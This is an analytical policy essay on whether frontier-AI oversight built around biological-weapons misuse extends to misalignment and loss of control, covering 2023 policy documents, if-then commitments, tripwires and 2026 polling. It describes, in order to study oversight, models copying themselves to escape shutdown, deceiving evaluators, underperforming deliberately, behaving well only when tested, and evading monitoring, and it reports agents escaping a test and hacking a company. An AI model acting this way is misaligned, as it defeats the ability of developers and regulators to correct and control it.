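# Biological misuse as an entry point for broader oversight of frontier AI

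## Biological misuse, loss of control and the oversight proposals of 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A model at the frontier one year may be unremarkable two years later. People can use these models for almost any intellectual task, so the dangers that researchers and governments associate with them range from biased answers to mass death. Two of the gravest are biological misuse and loss of control. Proposals for overseeing frontier AI have mentioned both together since at least 2023, although the two risks differ in most respects that matter to a regulator.

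Biological misuse means that a person uses an AI model to help make or release a biological weapon. Suppose someone with a grievance and a little college biology tries to produce a pathogen, gets stuck at a step that textbooks leave out, and asks a chatbot for help. If the chatbot can stand in for an experienced microbiologist, it removes one of the obstacles that keep such people harmless. Specialists use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Rules and company policies usually place biological weapons in a wider category, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The adversary in biological misuse is a person outside the company who uses the model as a tool.

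A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave senators an example at a hearing in July 2023: companies trained social media algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Misalignment might lead to loss of control, a graver condition in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a model with a long programming task and free access to its developer's servers might copy itself to an outside machine and keep working there after the operators try to shut it down. This could happen without anyone outside the company wishing harm, and the adversary, so far as the word fits, would be the model itself.

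Definitions of "loss of control" differ on how much must go wrong before the term applies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no agreement on whether the system must surpass human intelligence or whether people could regain control. They plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence and sorted them into degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; "strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the standard case. The choice of definition has legal consequences because California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both cover loss of control. Stix and colleagues read the EU definition as not requiring the loss to be irreversible.

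What a tester has to find out depends on who the adversary is. For biological misuse, testers mainly need to know the model's capability, meaning what it can do when asked, and how well its safeguards hold against a determined user. For loss of control, where the adversary is the model itself, they also need to know its propensity, meaning what it tends to do unasked, and the model may be able to mislead them. The remedies also differ, because a company can close a suspicious customer's account but cannot deal with its own model that way.

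### Evaluation, reporting and access

Three kinds of oversight arrangement recur in the policy documents. The first is evaluation, which means testing a model, either with a fixed set of questions and tasks or by red-teaming, in which testers probe the model as an attacker would. In an early case, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked a team of outside biosecurity specialists to red-team its models. According to Rocco Casagrande's written statement on the work, the team's rubric had several dozen questions about critical gaps in knowledge along the whole path to a biological weapon. The team also ran controlled experiments and developed evaluations for continued testing.

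Reporting covers what developers must tell a government or the public, such as test results before a release or an accident afterwards. At the July hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic senator in the chair, compared AI with aviation, where the authorities collect accident and incident reports. He said AI companies had no duty to report such events and nowhere to send a report. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, the witnesses nodded when he asked whether they would favour a reporting requirement.

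Access means letting outsiders test a model. Without it, a government has to rely on what the developer says. The quality of that access matters as much as having it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists what outside testers would need: experience with the newest models, the same features customers would get, enough money and time, and a way to get their findings to the public or a regulator. The paper also warns that a shallow audit gives false assurance.

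Nothing in these arrangements is specific to biology. A duty to report accidents can cover a pandemic or an escaped model, depending on what its drafters choose to include.

### Four documents of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, lists twenty-four authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to a note in the paper, not every author endorses every claim. Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough, and they proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. They defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose a severe threat to public safety. The first of their four examples of such abilities is letting a non-expert design and synthesise new biological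 or chemical weapons, followed by disinformation, cyberattack and, last, evading human control through deception.

Anderljung and colleagues could cite experiments for the first example, weapons, but only arguments for the last, evasion of control. In one experiment, researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules and obtained more than 40,000 candidates. In another, researchers connected a language model to laboratory equipment and found that it would in some cases plan the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Both experiments concerned chemistry, although the example groups biological and chemical weapons together. The arguments about evasion of control concerned where training methods might lead. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that it was unclear whether models would develop that way, but thought it "rash to dismiss the possibility".

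The standards that Anderljung and colleagues proposed give the two dangers nearly equal weight. A developer would assess which dangerous capabilities a model has and, separately, how controllable it is, including whether it can deceive its evaluators to escape oversight. They expected the second assessment to be harder and described how to evaluate controllability as an open area of research. They also tied the conditions of a model's release to its assessed risk, an approach similar to the if-then commitments that companies later adopted. They illustrated the four levels of risk only with examples from biology, ranging from a chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions to an assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture on its own. The last example also involves a good deal of autonomy, but readers will mainly remember the harm from the pathogen.

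One suggestion in the appendix is that a regulator might cover any broadly capable model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for instance 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps by a computer). Such a threshold favours neither danger, and it brings a model under the rules before anyone knows which danger the model carries.

The second document, a set of voluntary commitments, came from the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to it on 21 July 2023, as ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) reported. Eight more companies had joined by September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed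 in October.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the commitments, includes all three kinds of arrangement in a mild form. The companies promised to conduct red-teaming with help from independent experts, share information with governments about dangerous or emergent capabilities, and publish a report on each significant new model. The red-teaming was to give "significant attention" to five areas. The first is biological, chemical and radiological risks, in particular the ways a system could lower the barriers to developing or acquiring a weapon. The others, in order, are cyber capabilities, tool use, the capacity of models to copy themselves, and bias and other societal risks.

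Self-replication is one ingredient of loss of control. The White House text does not mention others, such as deception of evaluators or resistance to correction, and does not use the word "alignment". Its short opening summary omits even self-replication, listing the risks for companies to assess as "biological, cybersecurity, and societal". The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* still describes the testing as covering "bio, cyber, self-replication, and so on". Of the four documents, the White House text relies most plainly on a list, in which biology has a more prominent place and fuller wording than self-replication. The list applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but told the hearing four days later that they were unspecific and unenforceable.

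The third document came from that hearing, held on 25 July by the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023), the chief executive of Anthropic, grouped the risks of AI by when they would arise. He described bias, misinformation and similar problems as already present, and misuse for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology", as two to three years away. In the long term, he expected difficulty in controlling autonomous systems, which at the extreme could threaten humanity as a whole.

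Amodei gave most of his attention to the middle group. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could supply the specialised knowledge that parts of weapons production require. Existing systems could fill in some steps, "incompletely and unreliably", and Amodei thought a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years. He only outlined the findings and offered the senators private briefings on the rest. This is understandable with such material, but the senators had to take much of it on trust, and outsiders can check little of it.

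Amodei spoke only briefly about loss of control. He called the long-term risks at least potentially real but too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach easily, and he suggested addressing them indirectly, through nearer risks that "serve as practice". He ranked the risks the same way in his proposal for mandatory tests. Misuse of biology and other threats to national security should have top priority, he said, and the tests could also measure whether an autonomous system is able to escape control. When Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the panel, asked each witness at the end for one or two recommendations, Amodei described testing as "a scaffolding" that can begin with tests for a single danger and in time support tests for many. He also acknowledged that the long-term risks might not be very distant, telling Blumenthal that truly autonomous models were more than two or three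 years away but perhaps not a whole lot more.

His fellow witnesses ranked the dangers differently. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave equal weight to malicious users and misaligned systems as sources of severe harm. Russell, who had spent most of the previous decade on the problem of control, asked for a kill switch to be used whenever a system breaks into other computers or replicates itself. According to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), it was the biological danger that alarmed senators of both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript is more mixed. In his opening statement, Hawley attacked the power of a few large companies and did not mention biology. Blumenthal began with an image that, in his experience, rivets the public: an out-of-control, self-replicating machine that might create pandemic viruses.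 This image combined the biological danger with loss of control, and he combined them again later when he imagined a superhuman AI that develops such a virus on its own.

The last document is a diplomatic agreement from the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government convened at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit's purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In a single sentence, they traced the substantial risks of frontier AI to intentional misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were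 especially concerned about such risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The UK government's text therefore treats biology only as a field in which either danger might appear, and it does not mention biological weapons by name. In one respect, the declaration nevertheless defines the frontier more broadly than Anderljung and colleagues did. It includes narrow AI of comparable capability, whereas they had left specialised systems, such as one that optimises the virulence of pathogens, to other laws. The signatories favoured evaluations and safety testing, and they encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control", but they bound no company to do any of this. Governments were still willing to treat control as equal in importance to misuse, at least in a text without legal force, only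 a few months after Amodei had judged the subject hard to approach through policy.

The drafters of a later law that covers loss of control could have found the idea in any of these texts, so the focus on biology may have had no influence on that law. Did oversight of frontier AI extend from biological misuse to misalignment and loss of control, and if so, did the focus on biology cause it to?

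## The argument for starting with biological misuse, and the case against it

Amodei's remark to the senators, that tests could begin with a single danger and in time support tests for many, condenses a longer argument about where oversight should start. No author appears to have published the whole of it. Its parts lie scattered through policy papers by Anthropic and essays by Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025. Put together, they make five steps:

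1. Governments understand weapons misuse, and politicians of both parties take it seriously.
2. Testers can measure it.
3. Rules against it create arrangements for evaluation, reporting and access.
4. Developers and governments can reuse those arrangements for loss of control.
5. Someone will in fact extend them.

### Who states which step

Anthropic came closest to stating the strategy openly in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after Amodei's testimony. It describes the company's work on biology as "a test project" and the goal as a repeatable method for many subjects. The company wrote that national security was a good place to start because the field already had experts and governments are "naturally familiar" with it. This covers the first half of the first step. Anthropic did not mention political parties, so the claim of support from both parties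 is a reconstruction from reports such as Reuters' account of the July hearing. The essay *AI biorisk a dose of reality* partly confirms that claim. It objects to using the bioweapons threat to justify controls on open-source AI, but concedes that the threat has "captured the minds of federal policymakers".

The claim that testers can measure weapons misuse comes from Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), which identified national security as an area where outside testing already seemed useful and gave bioweapons and complex cyberattacks as examples. Some of the necessary knowledge is classified, so only certain governments could run the tests. Anthropic called autonomous behaviour, such as a model inserting vulnerabilities into the code it writes for a customer, "inherently hard to measure", but recommended building tools for that as well, as a form of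 insurance. The blog post *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* makes the same observation as a criticism, arguing that the untrained attacker dominates discussion because the scenario is "tractable and legible", although it has the least evidence behind it.

Karnofsky states the third step in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, where he argued that voluntary commitments could reduce risk by "prototyping, battle-testing, and building consensus around a potential framework for regulation". Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (2024) likewise calls company policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), its own set of such commitments, says that risk governance should be "exportable". In written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) asked for a law to make a federal testing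 body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, permanent so that the government could better evaluate capabilities relevant to national security.

One argument for starting with biological misuse is that the work can be reused for other risks. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its red-teaming agenda would probably help with longer-term risks, "such as deception", because addressing them also requires developers to decide which capabilities a model should not have, measure them and build mitigations. In 2024 it said that a third-party testing regime for current systems would also provide "infrastructure we can use for the systems of the future". Karnofsky's claim that many threats call for the same mitigations is narrower and easier to check. His example was strong security for a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run a copy of the model.

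The last step of the argument is a reconstruction. Anthropic expected more powerful systems to need more expansive testing, but legislatures may not require it. Anthropic (2026) widened the company's own requests, proposing that developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose results and incidents. The duties would apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reported that Amodei wanted the evaluations to cover biological weapons, cybersecurity, control over AI systems and automated research. Advocates have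 therefore extended their proposals beyond biological misuse, but this does not establish that lawmakers have done the same.

Almost all of these statements come from Anthropic or from Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties make their agreement weak evidence for the reasoning, but do not refute it.

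"Starting with biology" can mislead as a description of events. Anthropic's work on biology was deeper at first, but autonomy was among the risks it listed from the beginning. The post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* reproduces the company's September 2023 announcement of its first policy, which mentions in one sentence both terrorists using models to create bioweapons and models causing destruction by acting autonomously.

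### If-then commitments

Under an if-then commitment, a developer must have certain safeguards working once its model reaches a named capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or even developing it further, until they are. Karnofsky calls the triggering capability a tripwire.

This form of commitment is politically attractive because people can support it without agreeing on whether the danger is close. Those who expect a dangerous capability soon can sign because they expect the safeguards to apply soon, and sceptics can sign because, if they are right, the commitment will require little more than some tests. Anthropic published the first policy of this type in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. By March 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams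 and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

Karnofsky also sketched a path from voluntary commitments to regulation. For a year or two, companies would publish commitments and learn which tests and safeguards were practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would come next. Policymakers could then base regulations on what had worked, perhaps as soon as about two years after the paper. He did not think voluntary commitments would hold in the long run against large commercial opportunities.

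Three months later, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) set out five criteria for a good tripwire. It should connect to a plausible account of how harm would happen. The mitigations should be hard enough to need advance preparation. Without them, the capability should carry a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. The tripwire's description should guide the design of tests. Finally, the capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon.

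Weapons advice easily meets these criteria. Karnofsky could point to the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 cost the world economy, and he could describe a test for the capability in some detail. His list of six tripwires covers loss of control mainly through automated AI research. That tripwire is triggered by a model that can do the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for similar total costs, or that otherwise speeds up progress dramatically compared with 2022 to 2024. Such a model could be equivalent to hundreds of thousands of extra researchers. Methods might then change so quickly that models with dangerous goals of their own became more likely, a risk that Karnofsky called speculative and highly debatable. He included "evasion of oversight", the capability closest to loss of control itself, in a closing list of further possibilities, without a worked-out test.

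### Rewriting the weapons commitment for loss of control

Karnofsky works through the example of weapons advice in full in his paper on if-then commitments. He wrote no equivalent for loss of control, so the right-hand column below is a reconstruction, drawn mostly from his tripwire paper.

| Part | Weapons advice | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can advise a non-expert well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. | The model can do the work of a top AI company's research teams, or can evade the controls that its developer uses to watch and stop it. |
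| Tests | Novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model. | The model attempts long research tasks and tries to get past monitoring. Testers also study what it does unasked. |
| Safeguards | A determined user reliably fails to get the advice. | The developer monitors and limits the model's own actions, and has good evidence that it will not resist correction. |
| Security of weights | Terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. | Neither a foreign intelligence service nor the model itself can move the weights out. |
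| Timing | The developer checks before deployment, and secures the weights for as long as it stores them. | The developer checks during training, before internal use and throughout it. |
| If safeguards are not ready | The developer does not deploy or store the model. | The developer does not give the model tools or access to sensitive systems, and pauses training. |

Extending oversight from biological misuse to loss of control changes the trigger more than it seems to. For biological weapons, Karnofsky imagined an attacker with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and suggested 10 percent as a substantial chance of success. Capability alone can serve as the trigger here because some people already want such weapons. In a loss of control, the unwanted aim would have to arise in the model, so a highly capable model that never resists its operators poses little danger of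 this kind. However, a trigger based on bad behaviour would bring the safeguards into force only after the developer had caught the model misbehaving, and a capable model might hide it. It seems safer to keep a trigger based on capability and require the developer to prove, among other things, that the model is not prone to misbehave. Karnofsky similarly listed "assurance against rogue AI" among the mitigations, though he added that the science of detecting and avoiding such behaviour was young.

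Tests of propensity are the hardest part to convert. For weapons, Karnofsky described a ladder of tests. The top test is an experiment that nobody could run, in which novices try to make and release a real weapon while a control group works without the model. The next has participants do laboratory work with a pathogen that does not spread among people. In another design, a human expert answers participants' messages in place of a future model, which shows the steps where help matters most. The lowest tests are question sets, which are cheap and strictly easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them will hardly be able to guide a novice through the whole process.

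The same logic applies to a model's ability to do AI research. A model that fails short engineering problems is unlikely to replace a research team. The logic does not apply to propensity, because a model that is honest in an easy test may not be honest when the stakes are higher. The weapons tests also depend on researchers being able to draw out a model's best performance if they try hard enough. A misaligned model might deliberately underperform, or behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

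Most safeguards against biological misuse do not carry over to models that act on their own either. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users ask, and may try to remove dangerous knowledge from the models. When a model acts on its own, there may be no harmful request to refuse. Removing the knowledge that would help it escape control, mainly programming and AI research, would also remove much of what customers pay for. Screening might still work if the developer applied it to the model's own actions, and outside red-teamers could then test whether a model can evade it.

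Weight security carries over best to other risks. Karnofsky (2026) recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that at Anthropic it came to involve limits on how much data can leave the company's systems. These limits would slow a thief and should also slow a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere. The post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that some aspects of security would also help against misbehaviour by models that a company uses internally. However, the weapons commitment requires security that can stop terrorists, and a model that could automate AI research would need stronger security because it would attract state espionage. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to stop that within a couple of years without a pause or something close to it.

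For its biology project, Anthropic gave biosecurity specialists more than 150 hours with its model through a secure interface that lacked the usual safety monitoring. The contracts, the secure access and the rules for handling secret findings would also work for outside testers of misalignment. But the biosecurity specialists would be of little use for that testing, and their replacements would need to see more, including records of what the model does inside the company.

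In 2023 Anthropic began to pilot a process through which laboratories and others could report risks and mitigations to one another. An incident channel like this could also carry reports of an escaped model, but only if someone sends them. A loss-of-control incident may have no victim or witness outside the developer, so a reporting duty has to cover events on the developer's own servers.

For the same reason, a check made only before public release comes too late for loss of control, which becomes possible as soon as the developer lets a model work with real tools and access. Release matters for weapons advice because it gives potential attackers access to the model. Karnofsky also warned that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up through many smaller incidents. By that standard, the commitments would fit what Stix and colleagues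 call bounded and strict loss of control. For mere deviation, regulators would probably learn more from incident reports.

### Objections and replies

A law that lists particular weapons may stay limited to them. Anthropic remarked in 2024 that regulations are "accretive", meaning hard to remove, and they may be just as hard to widen. Karnofsky acknowledged in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that every change to legislation "presents a new political battle". Companies can revise their own policies faster. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, though the largest revision took a year from the time Karnofsky first pushed for it.

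He replied that lawmakers should leave the details open. They could require companies to publish risk management practices with general features such as outside audits. They could also set up institutes with money and qualified staff but limited powers, and strengthen them later if they earn trust. This answers the objection only if the law describes the danger broadly, and some biosecurity specialists would like lawmakers to limit the duty to biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* sensibly asks for access for independent evaluators and for compulsory tests, but the tests it describes cover only biological capability. A government could grant all of these requests without gaining the authority to ask whether a model deceives its operators.

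Concern about biology might not lead to rules on AI. The post *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues that a minimal strategy would begin with measures that act directly on the physical pathway to harm. Karnofsky acknowledged that restricting materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis could make a weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice. He thought it prudent to prepare measures on AI anyway, because a capability might emerge suddenly. That is a fair argument for doing both, but a legislature with limited time may require screening of DNA orders and consider the matter settled, in which case the third step fails.

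Another objection is that safeguards aimed at users take a lot of work and do not restrain the model itself. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated protections whose deployment measures were "narrowly focused" on CBRN weapons. Karnofsky said these required filters in every production system, constant updates, disputes over customers' exemptions, and negotiations with partners who serve the models on other platforms. He was unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he claimed that the company had shown it could carry out a difficult safety task across many departments, and that the experience would help with later defences "against misuse".

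*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers misuse by customers relatively unimportant beside misalignment and the theft of model weights, and judges companies much less prepared for those two. If that is right, work on biological misuse may have drawn people away from the greater dangers. The skill of running a company-wide safety project probably transfers to other risks, but that benefit is much smaller than the five-step argument needs, and it goes to the company, whereas the argument concerns public oversight.

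The argument also depends on evidence that is still inconclusive. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes Claude Opus 4 as the first real test of Anthropic's policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the model had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. Anthropic turned on stricter protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Karnofsky wrote that nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. He called this situation a "grey zone" and expected developers to stay in it for a long time.

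An if-then commitment assumes that tests can show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. When the results are inconclusive, developers pay for safeguards but cannot persuade anyone else of the danger, and politicians who backed oversight because of bioweapons may lose interest in all of it. Defenders can reply that the commitment is conditional, so weak evidence about one generation of models does not refute it, but this reply does less to hold the political coalition together. They can also point to other dangers. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the model Claude Mythos Preview had shown very real risks to cybersecurity, that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious autonomy risks might not be far behind. Concern about hacking could therefore sustain support for oversight if the biological case weakens, though any oversight that resulted would then be due to hacking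 rather than biological misuse.

The grey zone also helped undo part of the prototype when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, in February 2026. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments. Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it partly by arguing that the threat of a costly pause had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Williams and Freund became more positive about the revision because it added regular risk reports that also cover some internal models, but they noted that the company would largely be assessing itself.

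Karnofsky also concluded from this experience that it is "much easier" for regulation to require what developers already do. He noted that much of the promising regulation had come to require developers to have a policy of this type, but nothing close to passing required particular ambitious safeguards or a pause. If he is right, the fourth and fifth steps depend on company practice. Even if the biological rules work well, legislators will find it easy to write a duty on misalignment only where companies already assess misalignment.

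Starting with biological misuse may have been unnecessary. Amodei thought in 2023 that loss of control was too abstract for policymakers. But *Best practices already exist* reports that most of its author's direct briefings to policymakers used research on agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions by models that work with some independence. This shows what campaigners chose to present, not that it changed any votes. They had few such experiments to show in 2023, so biology may have been the better opening then even if it no longer is.

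### Four tests of the extension

The five steps are partly predictions, and the laws, filings and incidents since 2023 provide a way to check them. Four questions separate an extension that matters from one on paper:

1. Does the rule name loss of control, or describe it clearly enough that a developer could not leave it out?
2. Does it attach a duty comparable to the one for biological weapons, covering assessment, safeguards, reporting and outside access?
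3. Does the duty work in practice, so that developers act differently or authorities learn of events that they would otherwise have missed?
4. Did the focus on biology cause the extension?

A rule can meet only some of these criteria. For example, a statute might name both dangers but require serious testing for only one, or impose equal duties that no authority enforces.

Causation is the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the focus on biology. The case for it would be stronger if drafters began with a rule limited to weapons and then widened it, or if officials took over contracts, staff or test procedures from biological work. It would be weaker if loss of control was already in the first draft, or if lawmakers added it after an incident unrelated to biology. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's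 SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This supports the idea of a prototype but does not establish whether the focus on biology led to broader oversight, because the earliest of those frameworks already covered autonomous models. Biology could also have helped less directly, by winning votes for a law whose provisions on loss of control came from elsewhere. The evidence for that would be in what sponsors told their colleagues and the public while seeking support.

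## Polls, bills and federal policy: did weapons misuse win broader and more lasting support?

The first step of the argument is that governments understand weapons misuse and that politicians of both parties take it seriously. This is almost certainly true, but it is a reason to start with biology only if they understand loss of control less well or take it less seriously. Amodei thought in 2023 that they did. Polls from 2026 suggest that voters now worry about both dangers. Congress has passed no law on either, and federal policy has treated them unequally.

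### What voters say

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording and results of a poll that put both dangers to the same 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. This was a month before AI agents from OpenAI escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. The results in percent, with the wording shortened, were as follows:

| Danger named | Question | In favour | Democrats | Republicans |
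|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks | Support or oppose government safety testing, with arguments for and against | 59 | 56 | 65 |
| The same, plus threats to critical infrastructure | More safety review, or more focus on AI opportunity | 69 | 74 | 62 |
| Bioweapons and evasion of human control | Compulsory guardrails, or no regulation of AI systems | 78 | 82 | 77 |
| Loss of control | Agree or disagree that the risk is serious and Congress should ensure someone addresses it | 84 | 87 | 82 |
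| AI smarter than humans | Agree or disagree that companies should not build it until they can show control | 82 | 84 | 83 |

The questions on loss of control and weapons testing are too different for their results, 84 and 59 percent, to be compared. The weapons question included critics' fears of government influence over private companies and slower American development. The loss-of-control question presented the risk as serious and included no counterargument, and people answering surveys tend to agree with statements put to them. Support for weapons rules also varies considerably with wording. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 71 percent backed a bill requiring testing before release, including tests to check that bad actors could not turn the systems into weapons, although that question also gave both sides.

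The party split is also hard to interpret. Republicans were nine points more favourable than Democrats to testing for weapons risks, and more supportive of export controls and cybersecurity requirements for developers. That is consistent with the idea that national security arguments persuade people who otherwise dislike regulation. But when the pollsters set a very similar list of weapons against a policy of helping American companies develop AI quickly, Republicans were twelve points less favourable than Democrats. The alternative seems to matter more than the weapons. The poll used an online opt-in panel, and with only about 340 or 350 respondents from each party, a gap of nine or ten points could be due to chance.

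To compare the two dangers properly, a pollster would split a sample at random and change only the danger named in the question. None of these questions did that. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes another sound design, in which 400 registered voters and 120 experts rated the likelihood and impact of the same 18 scenarios, including terrorist AI weapons and existential risks. Rating every danger on the same scale removes much of the problem with wording, though 400 voters is a small sample for comparing parties.

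After the July incidents, pollsters asked about loss of control more directly. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults taken from 16 to 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to do so.

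These two polls are the best evidence that misuse still has an advantage with the public. They are weaker evidence for starting with biology, because neither question mentioned pathogens and "humans using AI to do harm" also covers fraud, deepfakes, surveillance, and attacks by foreign armies.

In other autumn polls, concern about control ranged from very high to fairly low, depending on how drastic an outcome the question described. An AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many gave the same importance to protecting workers, but only about half did so for technological innovation. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, described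 in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The parties differed more on this question, with 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk. In the same poll, 73 percent, including majorities in every partisan group, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

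By the autumn of 2026, loss of control was a familiar fear, probably familiar enough that a politician could raise it without a long explanation. But people may not have understood it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the AP interviewed, brought up the film *Terminator* and said that people relate to it, though his own main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A killer robot bears little resemblance to what regulators would have to look for, such as a model that behaves well only during testing. The popular picture of a bioweapon is probably closer to the real danger.

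The July incidents may have made this concern more urgent, but they cannot explain all of it, because the June poll had already found that 84 percent agreed Congress should act on loss of control. The available poll questions differ too much to measure a change. Opinion on Quinnipiac's broader question of whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life had barely moved since March.

### What a poll cannot show about lawmakers

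People can answer a poll without giving anything up, but a senator who sponsors a bill has less time for other bills, may annoy a president or a donor, and has to defend the details. A poll that finds 80 percent support for "control" does not show how many of those people would base their vote on the issue, or whether they would still support a licence that delayed a popular product.

Officials may divide by party where the public does not. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) analyses surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Republicans among them expressed significantly less support for government regulation of AI in general, and less for rules to make deployed systems safe, robust and fair. These were local officials, surveyed mostly before AI became a national issue, so the result is weak evidence of any particular senator's views. Still, it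 suggests that public polls may be a poor guide to Congress. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Public agreement across party lines therefore extends beyond weapons, although those who argue for starting with biology tend to assume it does not.

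The agreement may not be stable either. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, under a new president who favoured fast development, the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans, though overall confidence had hardly changed. This suggests that people took part of their view from their own party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide in September, when 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

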